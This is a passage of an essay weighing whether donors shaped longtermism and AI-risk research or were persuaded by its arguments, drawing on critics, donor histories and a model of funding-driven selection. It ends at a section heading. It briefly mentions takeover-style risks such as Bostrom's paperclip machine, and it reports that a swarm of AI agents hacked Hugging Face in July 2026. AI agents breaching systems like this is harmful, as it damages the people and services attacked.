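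Brennan argues on similar grounds that the real dispute is about facts. If Ord is right about the climate and no greater danger exists, longtermists should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. They think other dangers are greater, so they don't campaign for one. This answers the charge that longtermism must neglect the climate, but Brennan doesn't address Crary's point about indirect causes.

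So longtermism could support many agendas in theory, but longtermists have favoured a few. Besides AI, they work on engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Gleiberman counts biosecurity as part of the old agenda because transhumanists want to develop biotechnology. But if developing a technology and guarding against it both count as part of that agenda, so would almost anything a longtermist might do about technology.

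### Why the agenda might suit the funders

An agenda can suit donors by making them money or making them feel good about the money they have. On the financial benefit, Gleiberman describes the funders as technology billionaires with investments in AI, biotechnology, cryptocurrency and prediction markets, but she doesn't say what each of them owned.

Torres writes that longtermism tells the rich "exactly what they want to hear", which is that they needn't worry too much about global poverty or moderate climate change, and that they are better people for worrying about something grander. Gebru calls the TESCREAL movement's outlook a secular religion that suits billionaires because it never tells them they shouldn't be billionaires. In her example, it would tell Musk to treat racial discrimination in his factory as a small concern beside the fate of humanity. Crary adds that longtermists don't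 discuss the economic system that made their donors rich, so that the donors can see themselves as saviours instead of beneficiaries of injustice.

Torres's most striking example comes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, whose 2013 dissertation longtermists treat as a founding text. Beckstead wrote that it now seemed to him substantially more important to save a life in a rich country than in a poor one, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more. Crary reports that he later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are worth more in themselves and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first, but she says he hasn't disavowed the reasoning.

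Some rich technologists clearly like the theory. Crary cites Musk, who in 2022 called Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" "likely the most important paper ever written" and MacAskill's new book "a close match for my philosophy". But Musk wrote this nineteen years after the paper appeared, and his enthusiasm would be explained equally well if the argument had persuaded him, as donors themselves tend to say it did.

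Longtermism's appeal to a donor's conscience is also weaker evidence than it seems. Crary makes almost the same complaint about ordinary effective altruism, which she thinks fails to examine where wealth comes from and encourages the very rich to see themselves as great altruists. If giving away mosquito nets already let donors see themselves that way, it is unclear why they would also have needed a theory about the far future.

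Torres recalls that powerful people were once hard to interest in superintelligence. This is only weak evidence against the claim that longtermism was built to please its donors, because the people Torres names, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are AI scientists.

According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres also write that Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, Andreessen and other current or former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle. This can't all be philanthropy for research on AI risk or longtermism. Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in that field, reported in 2025 that its grants since 2014 totaled a little over $4 billion across all its causes, including malaria and farm animals.

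### Do the authors depend on the funders?

Crary notes that in 2022 the FTX Future Fund made two large grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, and committed roughly $7 million more to fellowships, prizes and similar projects at organisations with ties to MacAskill. Tallinn and Musk gave large sums to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked.

The main arguments for longtermism came before the funding. Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste" in 2003, two years before the Future of Humanity Institute opened, and Beckstead finished his dissertation two years before Open Philanthropy began to fund AI safety. *TESCREAL*, a later reference article by Torres, dates the movement to the early 1990s but its enormous influence in Silicon Valley only to about 2015. Dependence on donors could explain why longtermist institutes grew and why their staff stayed, but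 not what Bostrom wrote in 2003, unless he was already hoping for such donors. None of the critics offers evidence that he was.

The critics' own history further weakens the case that longtermism was built to suit its funders, because donors could not have asked for an agenda that existed before they gave. Gleiberman explicitly rejects the story that Silicon Valley money redirected effective altruism from mosquito nets to AI, since Ord, Shulman and others were interested in existential risk well before the largest gifts arrived. If she is right, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried didn't introduce that interest. Thiel's gifts to MIRI began early enough to matter more to this case, but MIRI already existed.

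Crary's lecture supports a better answer, because in her story the culture came first and the donors came later. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil all took part in the Extropians' email list in the 1990s, and Thiel later started the Singularity Summit with Yudkowsky and Kurzweil. On this account, nobody had to commission a theory. Philosophers who shared technologists' hopes and fears put them into a form that universities would respect, and rich technologists recognised their own outlook and paid for more.

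This is the most plausible form of the argument, but it is a weaker claim than the original suspicion. In this version, longtermism came from what people like the funders believed, whether or not the funders asked for anything. A shared culture can lead people to a true idea early as well as to a false one.

### The step to justification

Gleiberman's most detailed evidence of deliberate design concerns recruitment. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a funnel that it hoped would move people from casual interest to deep commitment. In her analysis, newcomers heard about poverty and giving, while the committed few worked on AI and longtermism. Jonas Vollmer, who helped run a fundraising group in the movement, said the same year that his group prioritised the long-term future but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

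Gleiberman also contrasts two of MacAskill's statements. In 2022 MacAskill told readers that he had taken a long time to come round to longtermism, and that he had tried to write the case that would have convinced him a decade earlier. In 2012 he was already writing approvingly that new effective altruists often started with poverty or animals and came to accept the arguments about existential risk. The earlier statement casts some doubt on the later one, though a person can approve of work to prevent extinction without yet accepting a general theory of the far future.

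Brennan replies that every social movement raises funds, seeks out good communicators and avoids putting people off. Gleiberman herself quotes a member who joined because of GiveWell's charities, took several years to accept longtermism and never felt duped. Someone who joined to fight malaria might still resent learning that the funnel was meant to lead them to longtermism.

This evidence fits badly with the conclusion that longtermism is a pretext. If the movement's leaders played down their interest in AI to avoid seeming strange, they must have had that interest, and people rarely hide a conviction they invented for show. On this account, the poverty message looks more like the public front than longtermism does.

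Gleiberman has "no doubt" that everyone in the longtermist movement believes they are doing good. Crary says the same of many longtermists, including donors, but argues that sincere people can still belong to a movement whose moral theory excuses a harmful economic system. Torres was once a sincere longtermist. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres attributes leaving the movement to wider reading, doubts about population ethics, and the history of violent utopian movements, and doesn't mention money.

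Crary's answer meets the objection that longtermists mean what they say, since people can reason from a motive they haven't noticed. But it also changes the conclusion from a claim about why longtermism was built to a claim about its effects. Longtermism could protect the rich whoever devised it and for whatever reason. To show that anyone built it for that purpose, the critics would have to rule out the simpler possibility that the people who devised it found the argument convincing.

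Crary comes closest to doing so, since she thinks longtermism is too poor a moral theory to have succeeded on its merits. But bad arguments also convince sincere people who have nothing to gain from them. And because her reply assumes that longtermism is a bad theory, an undecided reader can't use the history of its funding as a separate reason to reject it.

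## The case that the arguments came first and persuaded the donors

Defenders of the movement think people came to believe these arguments because they found them convincing, and that this was also true of the donors, including Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

Dates can show whether the arguments existed before the gifts. It is harder to check whether the arguments changed the donors' minds, because most of the evidence is the donors' own accounts, often given many years later.

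### The order of ideas and gifts

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid every person at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, until people were far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

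Good dealt with control in a single clause, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom made it the main problem. Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" (2001) is about how to give a machine goals that stay benevolent as it rewrites itself. Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003 made the danger part of a general theory of existential risk, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the full case. In the book's best-known example, a machine with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible uses the atoms in human bodies as raw material.

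| Idea | Published | First large gift in support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that design better machines could soon far surpass people (Good) | 1965 | Brian and Sabine Atkins to MIRI, 2000 | 35 years |
| People must design such a machine to be friendly (Yudkowsky) | 2001 | Thiel to MIRI, 2006 | 5 years |
| Existential risk is a distinct kind of danger (Bostrom) | 2002 | James Martin to Oxford, 2005 | 3 years |
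| Future lives make safety more important than speed (Bostrom) | 2003 | James Martin to Oxford, 2005 | 2 years |
| Book-length case that superintelligence threatens humanity (Bostrom) | 2014 | Musk to the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy's first AI safety grants, 2015 | 1 year |
| Longtermism, under that name (MacAskill) | 2017 | Open Philanthropy's first AI safety grants, 2015 | Gift came 2 years earlier |

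None of these donors could have commissioned Good's paper. But as the field grew, new ideas appeared closer in time to the funding, so their dates are weaker evidence that they were independent of it. By 2014 Bostrom had spent nine years running an institute that depended on donations. MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" after Open Philanthropy had begun paying for work that longtermists favour. Defenders can fairly reply that he was naming an existing view.

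MIRI complicates the sequence, because it had wealthy patrons before it turned to the dangers of AI. The Atkinses paid for an institute meant to speed AI up. It has focused on the dangers only since 2005, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he realised in late 2002 that he could do everything he was supposed to do and "Nature was still allowed to kill you".

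The institute was paying Yudkowsky grants for AI research at the time, according to the tax filings that *SIAI* reviews. He changed his mind while receiving its money, but its founders hadn't funded him to reach the view he came to. This is good evidence that nobody commissioned the argument, and also evidence that a patron made it easier for him to work it out.

### Thiel wanted to go faster

In a 2007 interview at the second Singularity Summit, a year after his first recorded gift to MIRI, Thiel explained why he supported the institute. In Reason's *Technology Is at the Center*, he called it "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". He said he gave to worthwhile causes that no market would pay for, with horizons of 20 to 40 years. Companies couldn't wait that long, and governments and universities found such work too unconventional.

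He would not put a number on the chance that machines would overtake people. He said nobody could have calculated the odds of a communist revolution in the early twentieth century either, yet people would have been wise to worry about one.

Thiel took the possibility seriously, but he drew a different lesson from it than Yudkowsky later did. The interviewer raised an argument by Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, that people should give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they were too dangerous. Thiel answered that if virtuous people gave them up, evil people would develop them, and that only a totalitarian world state could stop everyone. He wanted free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard".

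His other giving supports the same conclusion. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million in matching funds for the Methuselah Foundation's research on ageing, more than twice the total his foundation has given MIRI.

Thiel's later recollection is less reliable. The blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes part of his talk at the Oxford Union. In the talk, Thiel remembers the AI story of around 2003 as "generally a positive utopian one" and the institute as wanting faster progress with a little care. That may be true of 2003, but by the time of the 2007 interview, according to Reason, the institute's chief goal was to make sure that superintelligent machines would be friendly to humans. Thiel's memory of the institute is closer to his own opinions in 2007 than to the institute's.

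None of this shows that Yudkowsky changed Thiel's mind. It seems more likely that Thiel already had settled views about technology and found people he thought worth backing. He told Fortune (2014) that he liked gifts that do some good in themselves and also draw attention to wider issues. He spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit in 2013, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, but then had little to do with that circle.

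He also accepted warnings of danger more readily when the proposed remedy was better technology than when it was restraint. He dismissed Joy in 2007, and Gizmodo reported that after Yudkowsky came to want AI stopped, Thiel named him as the sort of person the Antichrist would be. Thiel did have an argument against restraint, so this isn't proof that he judged arguments by their conclusions. But of the four donors, he is the hardest to describe as a convert.

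### Tallinn read the essays before he gave

Tallinn's story fits the description much better. He sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company in 2005, and was looking for something to do. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007. He wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's more than 1,000 articles and blog posts and sort them by date, and spent most of a year reading them. Then he emailed Yudkowsky, and they talked for four hours in a café near San Francisco. Afterwards Tallinn gave MIRI $5,000.

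The article's dates imply that Tallinn and Yudkowsky met in 2009. Tallinn later said he was most persuaded by the idea of a machine repeatedly improving itself, which he had learned from Yudkowsky and credited to Good. This makes the influence of Good's 1965 paper on Tallinn's donations unusually easy to trace.

Fortune (2020) instead traces Tallinn's concern to his early investment in DeepMind, a London AI company. But DeepMind was founded only in 2010, and MIRI already described Tallinn as a donor in *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, an appeal for donations after its summit that year.

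The best evidence is a record from May 2011, when Karnofsky, then a sceptic, questioned Tallinn by phone and email. The two edited the notes of the call together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn said that MIRI was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He knew little about its research output, and thought its greatest contribution was pointing out the problem at all.

Karnofsky thought MIRI's work might be like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, also took part and doubted that MIRI's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to whatever people eventually built.

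Karnofsky also described an AI that would only report the likely results of different actions, much as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. Tallinn admitted that he hadn't considered one version of this. The next day he answered that someone could make such a system dangerous by connecting it to a simple program with a goal. When Karnofsky pressed him again, Tallinn hoped to put the objections to Bostrom, whom he expected to meet the following week. If Tallinn had commissioned the argument, he would probably not have needed to ask Bostrom how to defend it.

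Tallinn's reasons in 2011 didn't depend on longtermism either. He put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster this century at 10% or more. About 7 billion people were then alive, so even a 10% chance meant 700 million expected deaths. Someone who believed that could justify giving money to MIRI without a theory about future generations.

Tallinn then tried to persuade other rich people. In Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, a 2020 podcast interview, he recalls that Thiel warned him it wouldn't work. He says he went on to speak to about a thousand billionaires, with very little success. That would have been roughly half the world's billionaires in 2020, so the number must be imprecise. He adds that Musk and Moskovitz became interested independently of him.

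Tallinn persuaded few of the rich people he approached, which suggests that the argument did not appeal to the rich simply because it suited them, and that it is not strong enough to persuade everyone who hears it. Something about the few who accepted it, such as a background in programming, may have mattered as much as the reasoning.

### Staff brought Moskovitz and Tuna to AI

In 2011 Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to MIRI, although he agreed with many of its views, because few people better placed than he was to judge it had endorsed it. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) traces his change of mind through Open Philanthropy's documents. Its staff briefly investigated AI risk in 2015. Bostrom's book and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute then helped convince Karnofsky that no established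 field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Tuna took longer to persuade. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, she says that her heart was in global health and that at first she didn't fully feel her colleagues' urgency about AI. She changed her mind because she watched AI improve year after year and trusted the colleagues closest to it, not because of any single argument.

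Tuna therefore helped pay for the work for some time before she shared the conviction behind it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that she wanted a theory to justify a cause she already favoured. But she gave this account after the AI boom, and she speaks only for herself, not for Moskovitz. Karnofsky's change of mind is better documented, because he gave his reasons both when he refused and when he reversed his position.

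Karnofsky's reasons are open to criticism. In 2011 he counted MIRI's lack of expert support against it. By 2016 he had decided that there were no true experts, which made that lack much less damaging. This change removed the main outside check on his judgement, though it may have been, as he believed, a sensible response to new information.

The material that helped persuade the man advising Moskovitz on what to fund also had patrons. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at an institute that depended largely on donations, and Tallinn had co-founded the institute that published the letter. Tallinn may never have persuaded Moskovitz of anything himself, but he helped set up an institution whose work reached Moskovitz's adviser.

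### MacAskill met Bankman-Fried before the fortune

Bankman-Fried was a third-year student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met MacAskill. According to Táíwò and Stein's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, MacAskill pitched him "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate more. Bankman-Fried took this advice and went into trading, then worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and later started FTX.

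Bankman-Fried was a student with no fortune when he met MacAskill, so the influence must at first have run from MacAskill to him. The meeting is evidence about how he came to effective altruism, but it doesn't explain how he came to care about AI or the far future. The pitch that Táíwò and Stein describe was about how to earn and give money, not about superintelligence. They are also critics who didn't attend the meeting and wrote about it years later, just after FTX collapsed.

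They draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that MacAskill's courting of rich and soon-to-be-rich people guaranteed that the movement's agenda would stay close to its donors' interests. "Guaranteed" is too strong, because MacAskill approached Bankman-Fried with a proposal of his own and was writing approvingly about work on existential risk by 2012. But a movement that encourages its members to become rich and fund it can come to depend on people it once taught. By 2022 MacAskill was advising the fund that gave away Bankman-Fried's money.

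The sincerity of Bankman-Fried's conversion is also harder to judge than Tallinn's. Táíwò and Stein write that his public commitment to effective altruism helped FTX attract investment, so he had a business reason to profess the belief whether or not he held it.

### Should donors fund what others neglect?

People who think the arguments persuaded the donors usually defend philanthropy itself too. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, did so in an interview in September 2026. He had joined more than a decade earlier to research global health, and was "a bit skeptical" about novel causes such as AI risk (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He now thinks the early bets on AI "have aged really well and look quite prescient".

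He argues that philanthropy should pay for work that has a strong ethical case but that neither most voters nor a market would support. His examples include farm animals, global health and AI. He doubts that governments will move as fast as AI does, and he doesn't necessarily want companies to regulate themselves.

Berger cites Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped to start, as evidence that this can work. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. Berger says infrastructure like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

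The Redwood case is good evidence that donors can prepare for a problem before most people take it seriously. It doesn't establish that the early grants did more good than harm overall, since they also include the one to OpenAI that critics blame for helping to speed up the AI race. AI's growing importance also doesn't show what motivated the donors in 2015, because a decision can turn out well for reasons the person making it never considered.

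Berger recalls that Coefficient's original case for AI safety was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Tallinn argued differently in 2011. His estimate of the probability was high enough to justify action for the sake of people already alive, whereas a case based on a very low probability may depend on counting future generations, as longtermists do. The donors had different reasons, so no single argument can have persuaded them all.

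Thiel had made almost the same defence of philanthropy in 2007, when he said that he gave where markets, governments and universities would not. He used it to justify funding life extension as well as MIRI. The defence gives donors a reason to look beyond popular causes but no way to choose among unpopular ones, and there are always more neglected ideas than anyone can fund. Tuna partly addresses this difficulty in the Stanford PACS interview. She says that neglect alone isn't enough, since people sometimes neglect a problem because it is so hard, and that Coefficient also considers whether a problem is important and whether money could help solve it.

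Tuna counts it as an advantage that philanthropists, unlike governments and companies, don't have to answer to voters or shareholders. The same freedom leaves more of the decision about what to fund to the donors and the staff they trust. If they are biased towards some kinds of problem, no election or loss of customers will correct that bias.

### A convert can still be a patron

The early dates can't show what would have happened to the arguments without money. Good's idea went 35 years without a funder, and few people worked on it. Within ten years of the Atkinses' gift, the idea had a full-time institute, a yearly conference and a growing list of donors. Enormous improvements in computers and the internet may also have contributed. But the history fits the view that an argument needs funding as well as someone to think of it.

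Yudkowsky is the clearest case. The institute moved him from grants to a salary in 2006, when Thiel and other large donors arrived and its pay to officers rose sharply. According to *SIAI*, he could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer, so greed is a poor explanation of his views. Still, he needed an income, and while working there he wrote a long series of essays on rationality, which he had finished by 2009. Tallinn spent most of a year reading Yudkowsky's work. If some of what he read was written after 2006, Thiel's money helped pay for the writing that persuaded him.

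Researchers who are persuaded by an argument may also do nothing about it without funding, because it is much easier to act when there is a grant to apply for. A graduate student told Taillandier and colleagues that thinking about population ethics had persuaded him to work on AI safety despite earlier doubts. A computer science professor told them that he might spend more time on it if he were a better person, but that he would then stop getting funding and be unable to support as many students.

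The donors may also have been receptive because the idea flattered them. According to it, the most important problem in the world is technical, and programmers and the people who pay them may decide the fate of humanity. Tallinn relied on his long experience as a programmer when he vouched for MIRI's staff in 2011, and Popular Science describes him as approaching life as one big programming problem. The argument may have seemed clearer and more attractive to someone like him than to others.

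But the idea also implies that technologists' own industry may kill everyone, and few people enjoy hearing that about their work. Flattery is also a poor explanation for Tuna's support, since she preferred another cause and took years to feel the urgency of this one. Even if the argument did please some donors, it may also have persuaded them.

Critics stress that concern about AI came before the theory, while defenders stress that it came before the money. Both can be right about the order.

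Concern about AI appeared years before large gifts did, which counts heavily against the explanation that donors invented it. But the date doesn't help us choose between the other two explanations, that longtermism grew out of the hopes and fears of a small circle or that the arguments were good and slowly won over readers, because early concern is equally likely under both. Choosing between them would require a different kind of evidence, such as letters in which Bostrom or Yudkowsky softened a conclusion to please a donor, or kept one that they knew would lose them a gift.

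## The case that money selected ideas without anyone arguing in bad faith

Even if every longtermist sincerely believes in longtermism and no donor ever asked a philosopher to change a word, money could still explain why the view has so many academic defenders, by determining who can afford to keep working.

Most of the evidence against bad faith, including Tallinn's year of reading, Karnofsky's slow change of mind and Bostrom's early papers, is compatible with this explanation, because it concerns what happened to the arguments after someone had honestly made them. But because the explanation fits so many facts, it gets little support from any of them. Supporting it would take evidence that donors favoured one view among researchers of similar ability, and that this changed who stayed in the field.

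### Holman and Bruner's model

Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner described the mechanism in "Experimentation by Industrial Selection" (2017), using the example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Some researchers expected these drugs to prevent heart attacks and others doubted it. Both groups were honest, but drug companies funded the group that expected the drugs to work. According to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), studies that measured irregular heartbeats found the drugs highly successful, and thousands of patients had died by the time later studies counted deaths and found that the drugs made death substantially more likely.

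Holman and Bruner's computer simulation, described in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023), adapts a "bandit" model, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler who faces several machines with unknown odds must decide how long to try them all before sticking with the one that seems to pay best. Scientists choosing between two treatments have much the same problem (*Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

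In Holman and Bruner's version there are 20 scientists and two treatments. The better treatment succeeds 50% of the time and the worse one 45%. The simulation works like this:

1. Each scientist has a method with a built-in bias, which the program draws at random from a bell curve. The bias makes a treatment look better or worse than it is, and the scientist doesn't know about it.
2. Scientists test whichever treatment they currently think is better.
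3. They revise their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
4. A company sets a threshold and funds every scientist whose method favours the company's preferred result by more than that amount.
5. Funded scientists become more productive, so their results make up more of what everyone else sees.
6. Some scientists leave and newcomers arrive.

Even with little funding and a low threshold, the community moves away from agreement on the better treatment. The effect is stronger when the scientists' methods differ more, because the company has more to choose from, although philosophers of science usually think variety protects against bias.

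Suppose, for example, that the methods distort only the results for the worse treatment. A method must then inflate that treatment's success rate by more than five percentage points to make it look better than the other. If the biases have a standard deviation of two points, about 0.6% of scientists have such a method, and a community of 20 probably contains none. If the standard deviation is five points, about 16% do, or three scientists in 20, and the company can fund all three.

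In the simulation, a public agency that rewarded productive scientists made the problem worse, because the company's money had already made its favourites more productive. The agency helped only when it ignored industry-funded work when judging applicants. The academic job market could favour longtermism in the same way, since a philosopher with a funded research post has more time to write than one with a full teaching load, and hiring committees count publications.

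Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that the simulated company knows every scientist's bias in advance, which no real company could. In their own simulation of 100 scientists, the company starts without this knowledge and learns from the results of the scientists it funds. It still often prevents the scientists from agreeing on the truth. Adding a second funder that chooses at random weakens the effect, though in some runs the scientists still never reach agreement.

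Their objection matters less for philosophy. A donor who wants to know whether a philosopher favours longtermism can read the philosopher's papers.

Other differences between drugs and longtermism are harder to deal with. Someone eventually counted the deaths from the heart drugs, but nobody can run repeated trials on whether advanced AI destroys civilisations. If donors did select a mistaken view, the mistake would take longer to discover. Holman and Bruner's simulation also assumes that the conclusion the company prefers is false, whereas the truth of longtermism is in dispute.

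Selection can favour true claims too. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* gives the example of Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The tobacco industry supported his work and found it useful because it drew attention to a cause other than smoking. By analogy, AI risk could be real and still get more attention than it deserves compared with other dangers.

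The same paper warns that a model can show only how something might have happened. For the tobacco industry, historians also had documents about what the companies were trying to do.

### An even split becomes 89 to 11

The basic effect can be worked out by hand. Suppose two views start with ten researchers each. Donors prefer one view, and 80% of its supporters stay in the field each round, compared with 40% of the other view's supporters. A round might be three years, the length of a typical research post.

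| After round | Funded view | Other view | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 50 to 50 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 67 to 33 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 80 to 20 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 89 to 11 |

An outsider who surveyed the field after the third round would find a strong consensus among experts who were all sincere, even though nobody had changed their mind.

The split depends only on the ratio between the two rates. If 60% and 30% stayed, the field would shrink faster but would still end up at 89 to 11.

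Real fields also recruit. Suppose enough newcomers join each round to bring the total back to 20, and they divide evenly between the two views. The split is then only about 70 to 30 after three rounds, and it never passes 75 to 25 however long the process continues. If the newcomers instead take their views from the people who train them, in proportion to the numbers on each side, the split still reaches 89 to 11. So it matters a great deal whether donors pay only for research or also for the fellowships and courses through which people enter the field.

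The 80% and 40% figures are invented, and the table would look the same if the funded view had better arguments and donors had noticed. A lopsided field is therefore weak evidence that ideas succeeded for reasons other than merit.

Cremer and Kemp, whose dispute with their colleagues is described below, report a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. They argue that the most influential approach to existential risk relies on one demanding form of consequentialism. Selection by funding would produce this gap between the field and philosophers in general, but so could people's own choice of subject. Malaria researchers, for example, probably think malaria matters more than other scientists do, even if donors have no influence on their views.

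### What Cremer and Kemp reported

The most direct testimony comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked at institutes with technology donors, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Democratising Risk* (2021) criticised what it called the techno-utopian approach, a combination of transhumanism, strong longtermism and the view that more happy lives are always better. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from this moral outlook and to give the public more say.

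In an EA Forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described how colleagues had reacted to the paper. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree, and the published text was version 28. Many reviewers engaged with the arguments and improved them. Others tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Senior scholars said in private that criticising the movement's central figures could cost people grants from organisations such as Open Philanthropy.

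By Cremer's account, the two authors lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Other effective altruists thanked them privately but did not want their names connected with it. Yet Cremer wrote of the fears about funding, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

Several grantmakers replied. MacAskill was sorry to hear what had happened and offered to find funding for detailed criticism of longtermism or its practical conclusions. Another promised that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutes. A third wrote that whoever had predicted anger from funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, was also interested in paying for critiques.

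One commenter thought the paper had met hostility mainly because it asserted too much without enough argument. They also asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined", and what trying to prevent publication had actually involved.

Cremer's post doesn't settle this, because it names none of the senior scholars and describes no grant that a funder refused or withdrew because of the paper. Anonymity is understandable if people fear for their jobs, but it means readers can't check the account. In their replies, the funders make promises about future decisions but cite no earlier case in which a critic applied and got the money. Kemp was still at the Cambridge centre when he spoke to MIT Technology Review in October 2022, so publishing the paper hadn't quickly ended his career there.

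The replies also could not recover criticism that people had already decided not to write. Although the post is good evidence that some people in the field were afraid of funders, it does little to show that funders had given them reason to be.

The commenter who had criticised the paper argued that funders may rightly stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments. Another commenter replied that judgements of quality are hard to separate from disagreement with the conclusions. If that is right, a funder could sincerely try to back only good work and still select for its own opinions without realising it.

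Cremer and Kemp also counted citations. By May 2021, Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 between them, while a 2018 paper proposing a different way to think about existential risk had 24. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect; Bostrom's papers had been out for much longer.

### Building a field in philosophy

In Holman and Bruner's model, the company chooses among scientists already at work. Much of the money for longtermism instead created new posts. David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticised longtermism while working at the Global Priorities Institute, told New Humanist that there had been "very deliberate field building within academia". He named research centres at Oxford, Cambridge, New York University, Berkeley, Austin and Harvard. He said effective altruists targeted philosophy and succeeded partly because hardly anyone else was investing in it.

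Selection by funding is more plausible in philosophy than in medicine because a few million dollars can pay for a large share of the research posts in one subfield of philosophy, but is only a small part of what the world spends on heart disease.

Thorstad's career shows how this can work. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an interview with the podcasters Pierson and Gibert, he recalls looking for work in 2020, when universities were withdrawing job offers because of the pandemic. The Global Priorities Institute offered a good postdoctoral post that required him to spend half his time on longtermism. He was interested in the subject anyway and was free to reach his own conclusions, but the contract set how much time he would spend on it.

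The funding therefore determined the topic but not the conclusions. This is still a form of selection, since a philosopher who spends three years on longtermism isn't working on something else. But this milder form would produce many papers about longtermism, some of them critical, whereas the toy case produces a field whose members agree.

Thorstad also thinks that concern about existential risk has crowded out other work on the ethics of AI, because universities can't compete with the philanthropic money and media attention. Leah Pierson, one of the hosts, disagreed because she had noticed plenty of academic jobs and grants in AI ethics unrelated to existential risk. Neither gave counts. Thorstad doesn't attribute the rise of longtermism to money alone. He calls the argument from the size of the future "a decent argument" and also points to the movement's roots in transhumanism.

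Pierson and Gibert report that Open Philanthropy increased its grants for global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022, and that most effective altruists now rank a longtermist cause first. Opinion and money moved in the same direction, as we would expect if funding selected ideas. But effective altruists' opinions had been shifting since 2015, and a funder that found the arguments convincing would also have spent more.

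### An argument inside the movement

Taillandier and colleagues looked more closely at how priorities changed. They combined three studies that they had begun separately and added 40 interviews for the joint paper, bringing the total to 217. Of these, 60 were for the study of neglected tropical diseases, 96 for the study of meat grown from animal cells, and 61 for the study of transhumanism and existential risk, including AI safety.

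To fight tropical diseases, effective altruists mostly paid to distribute treatments that already worked, but in AI safety they set out to create the expertise. Between 2016 and 2023, Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to AI research with a focus on safety.

People inside the movement disagreed about this. A researcher at Open Philanthropy described "a little bit of a disconnect" between leaders drawn to existential risk and the wider community. A fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute explained that counting astronomical numbers of future people had made work on malaria look less valuable. The fellow hoped this was not just "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

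Taillandier and colleagues attribute the movement's changing priorities to "struggles between conflicting moral and economic expectations", and conclude that it did not simply move from mosquito nets to AI. Their account fits poorly with the toy case, in which nobody argues or changes their mind. At least one interviewee did change his mind. He was the graduate student who decided to work on AI safety because of arguments from population ethics.

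One side in a struggle can still have more money. Karnofsky was one of the leaders who favoured existential risk and also ran the organisation that recommended the largest grants. His side could win over some people by argument and outlast others by paying its supporters. The interviews can't separate these effects, because the researchers spoke mainly to people who were active in the field, and selection would show up most clearly among those who had left or never got in.

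The study also contains evidence of selection in the opposite direction, since the computer science professor interviewed for it avoided AI safety to protect his existing funding. Ordinary academic funders also have preferences, which for years seem to have worked against AI risk. Without Tallinn or Moskovitz, funders' preferences would still have shaped the field. The two donors' grants may have corrected an existing bias, replaced it with a new one, or done some of each.

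### Are a few funded critics enough?

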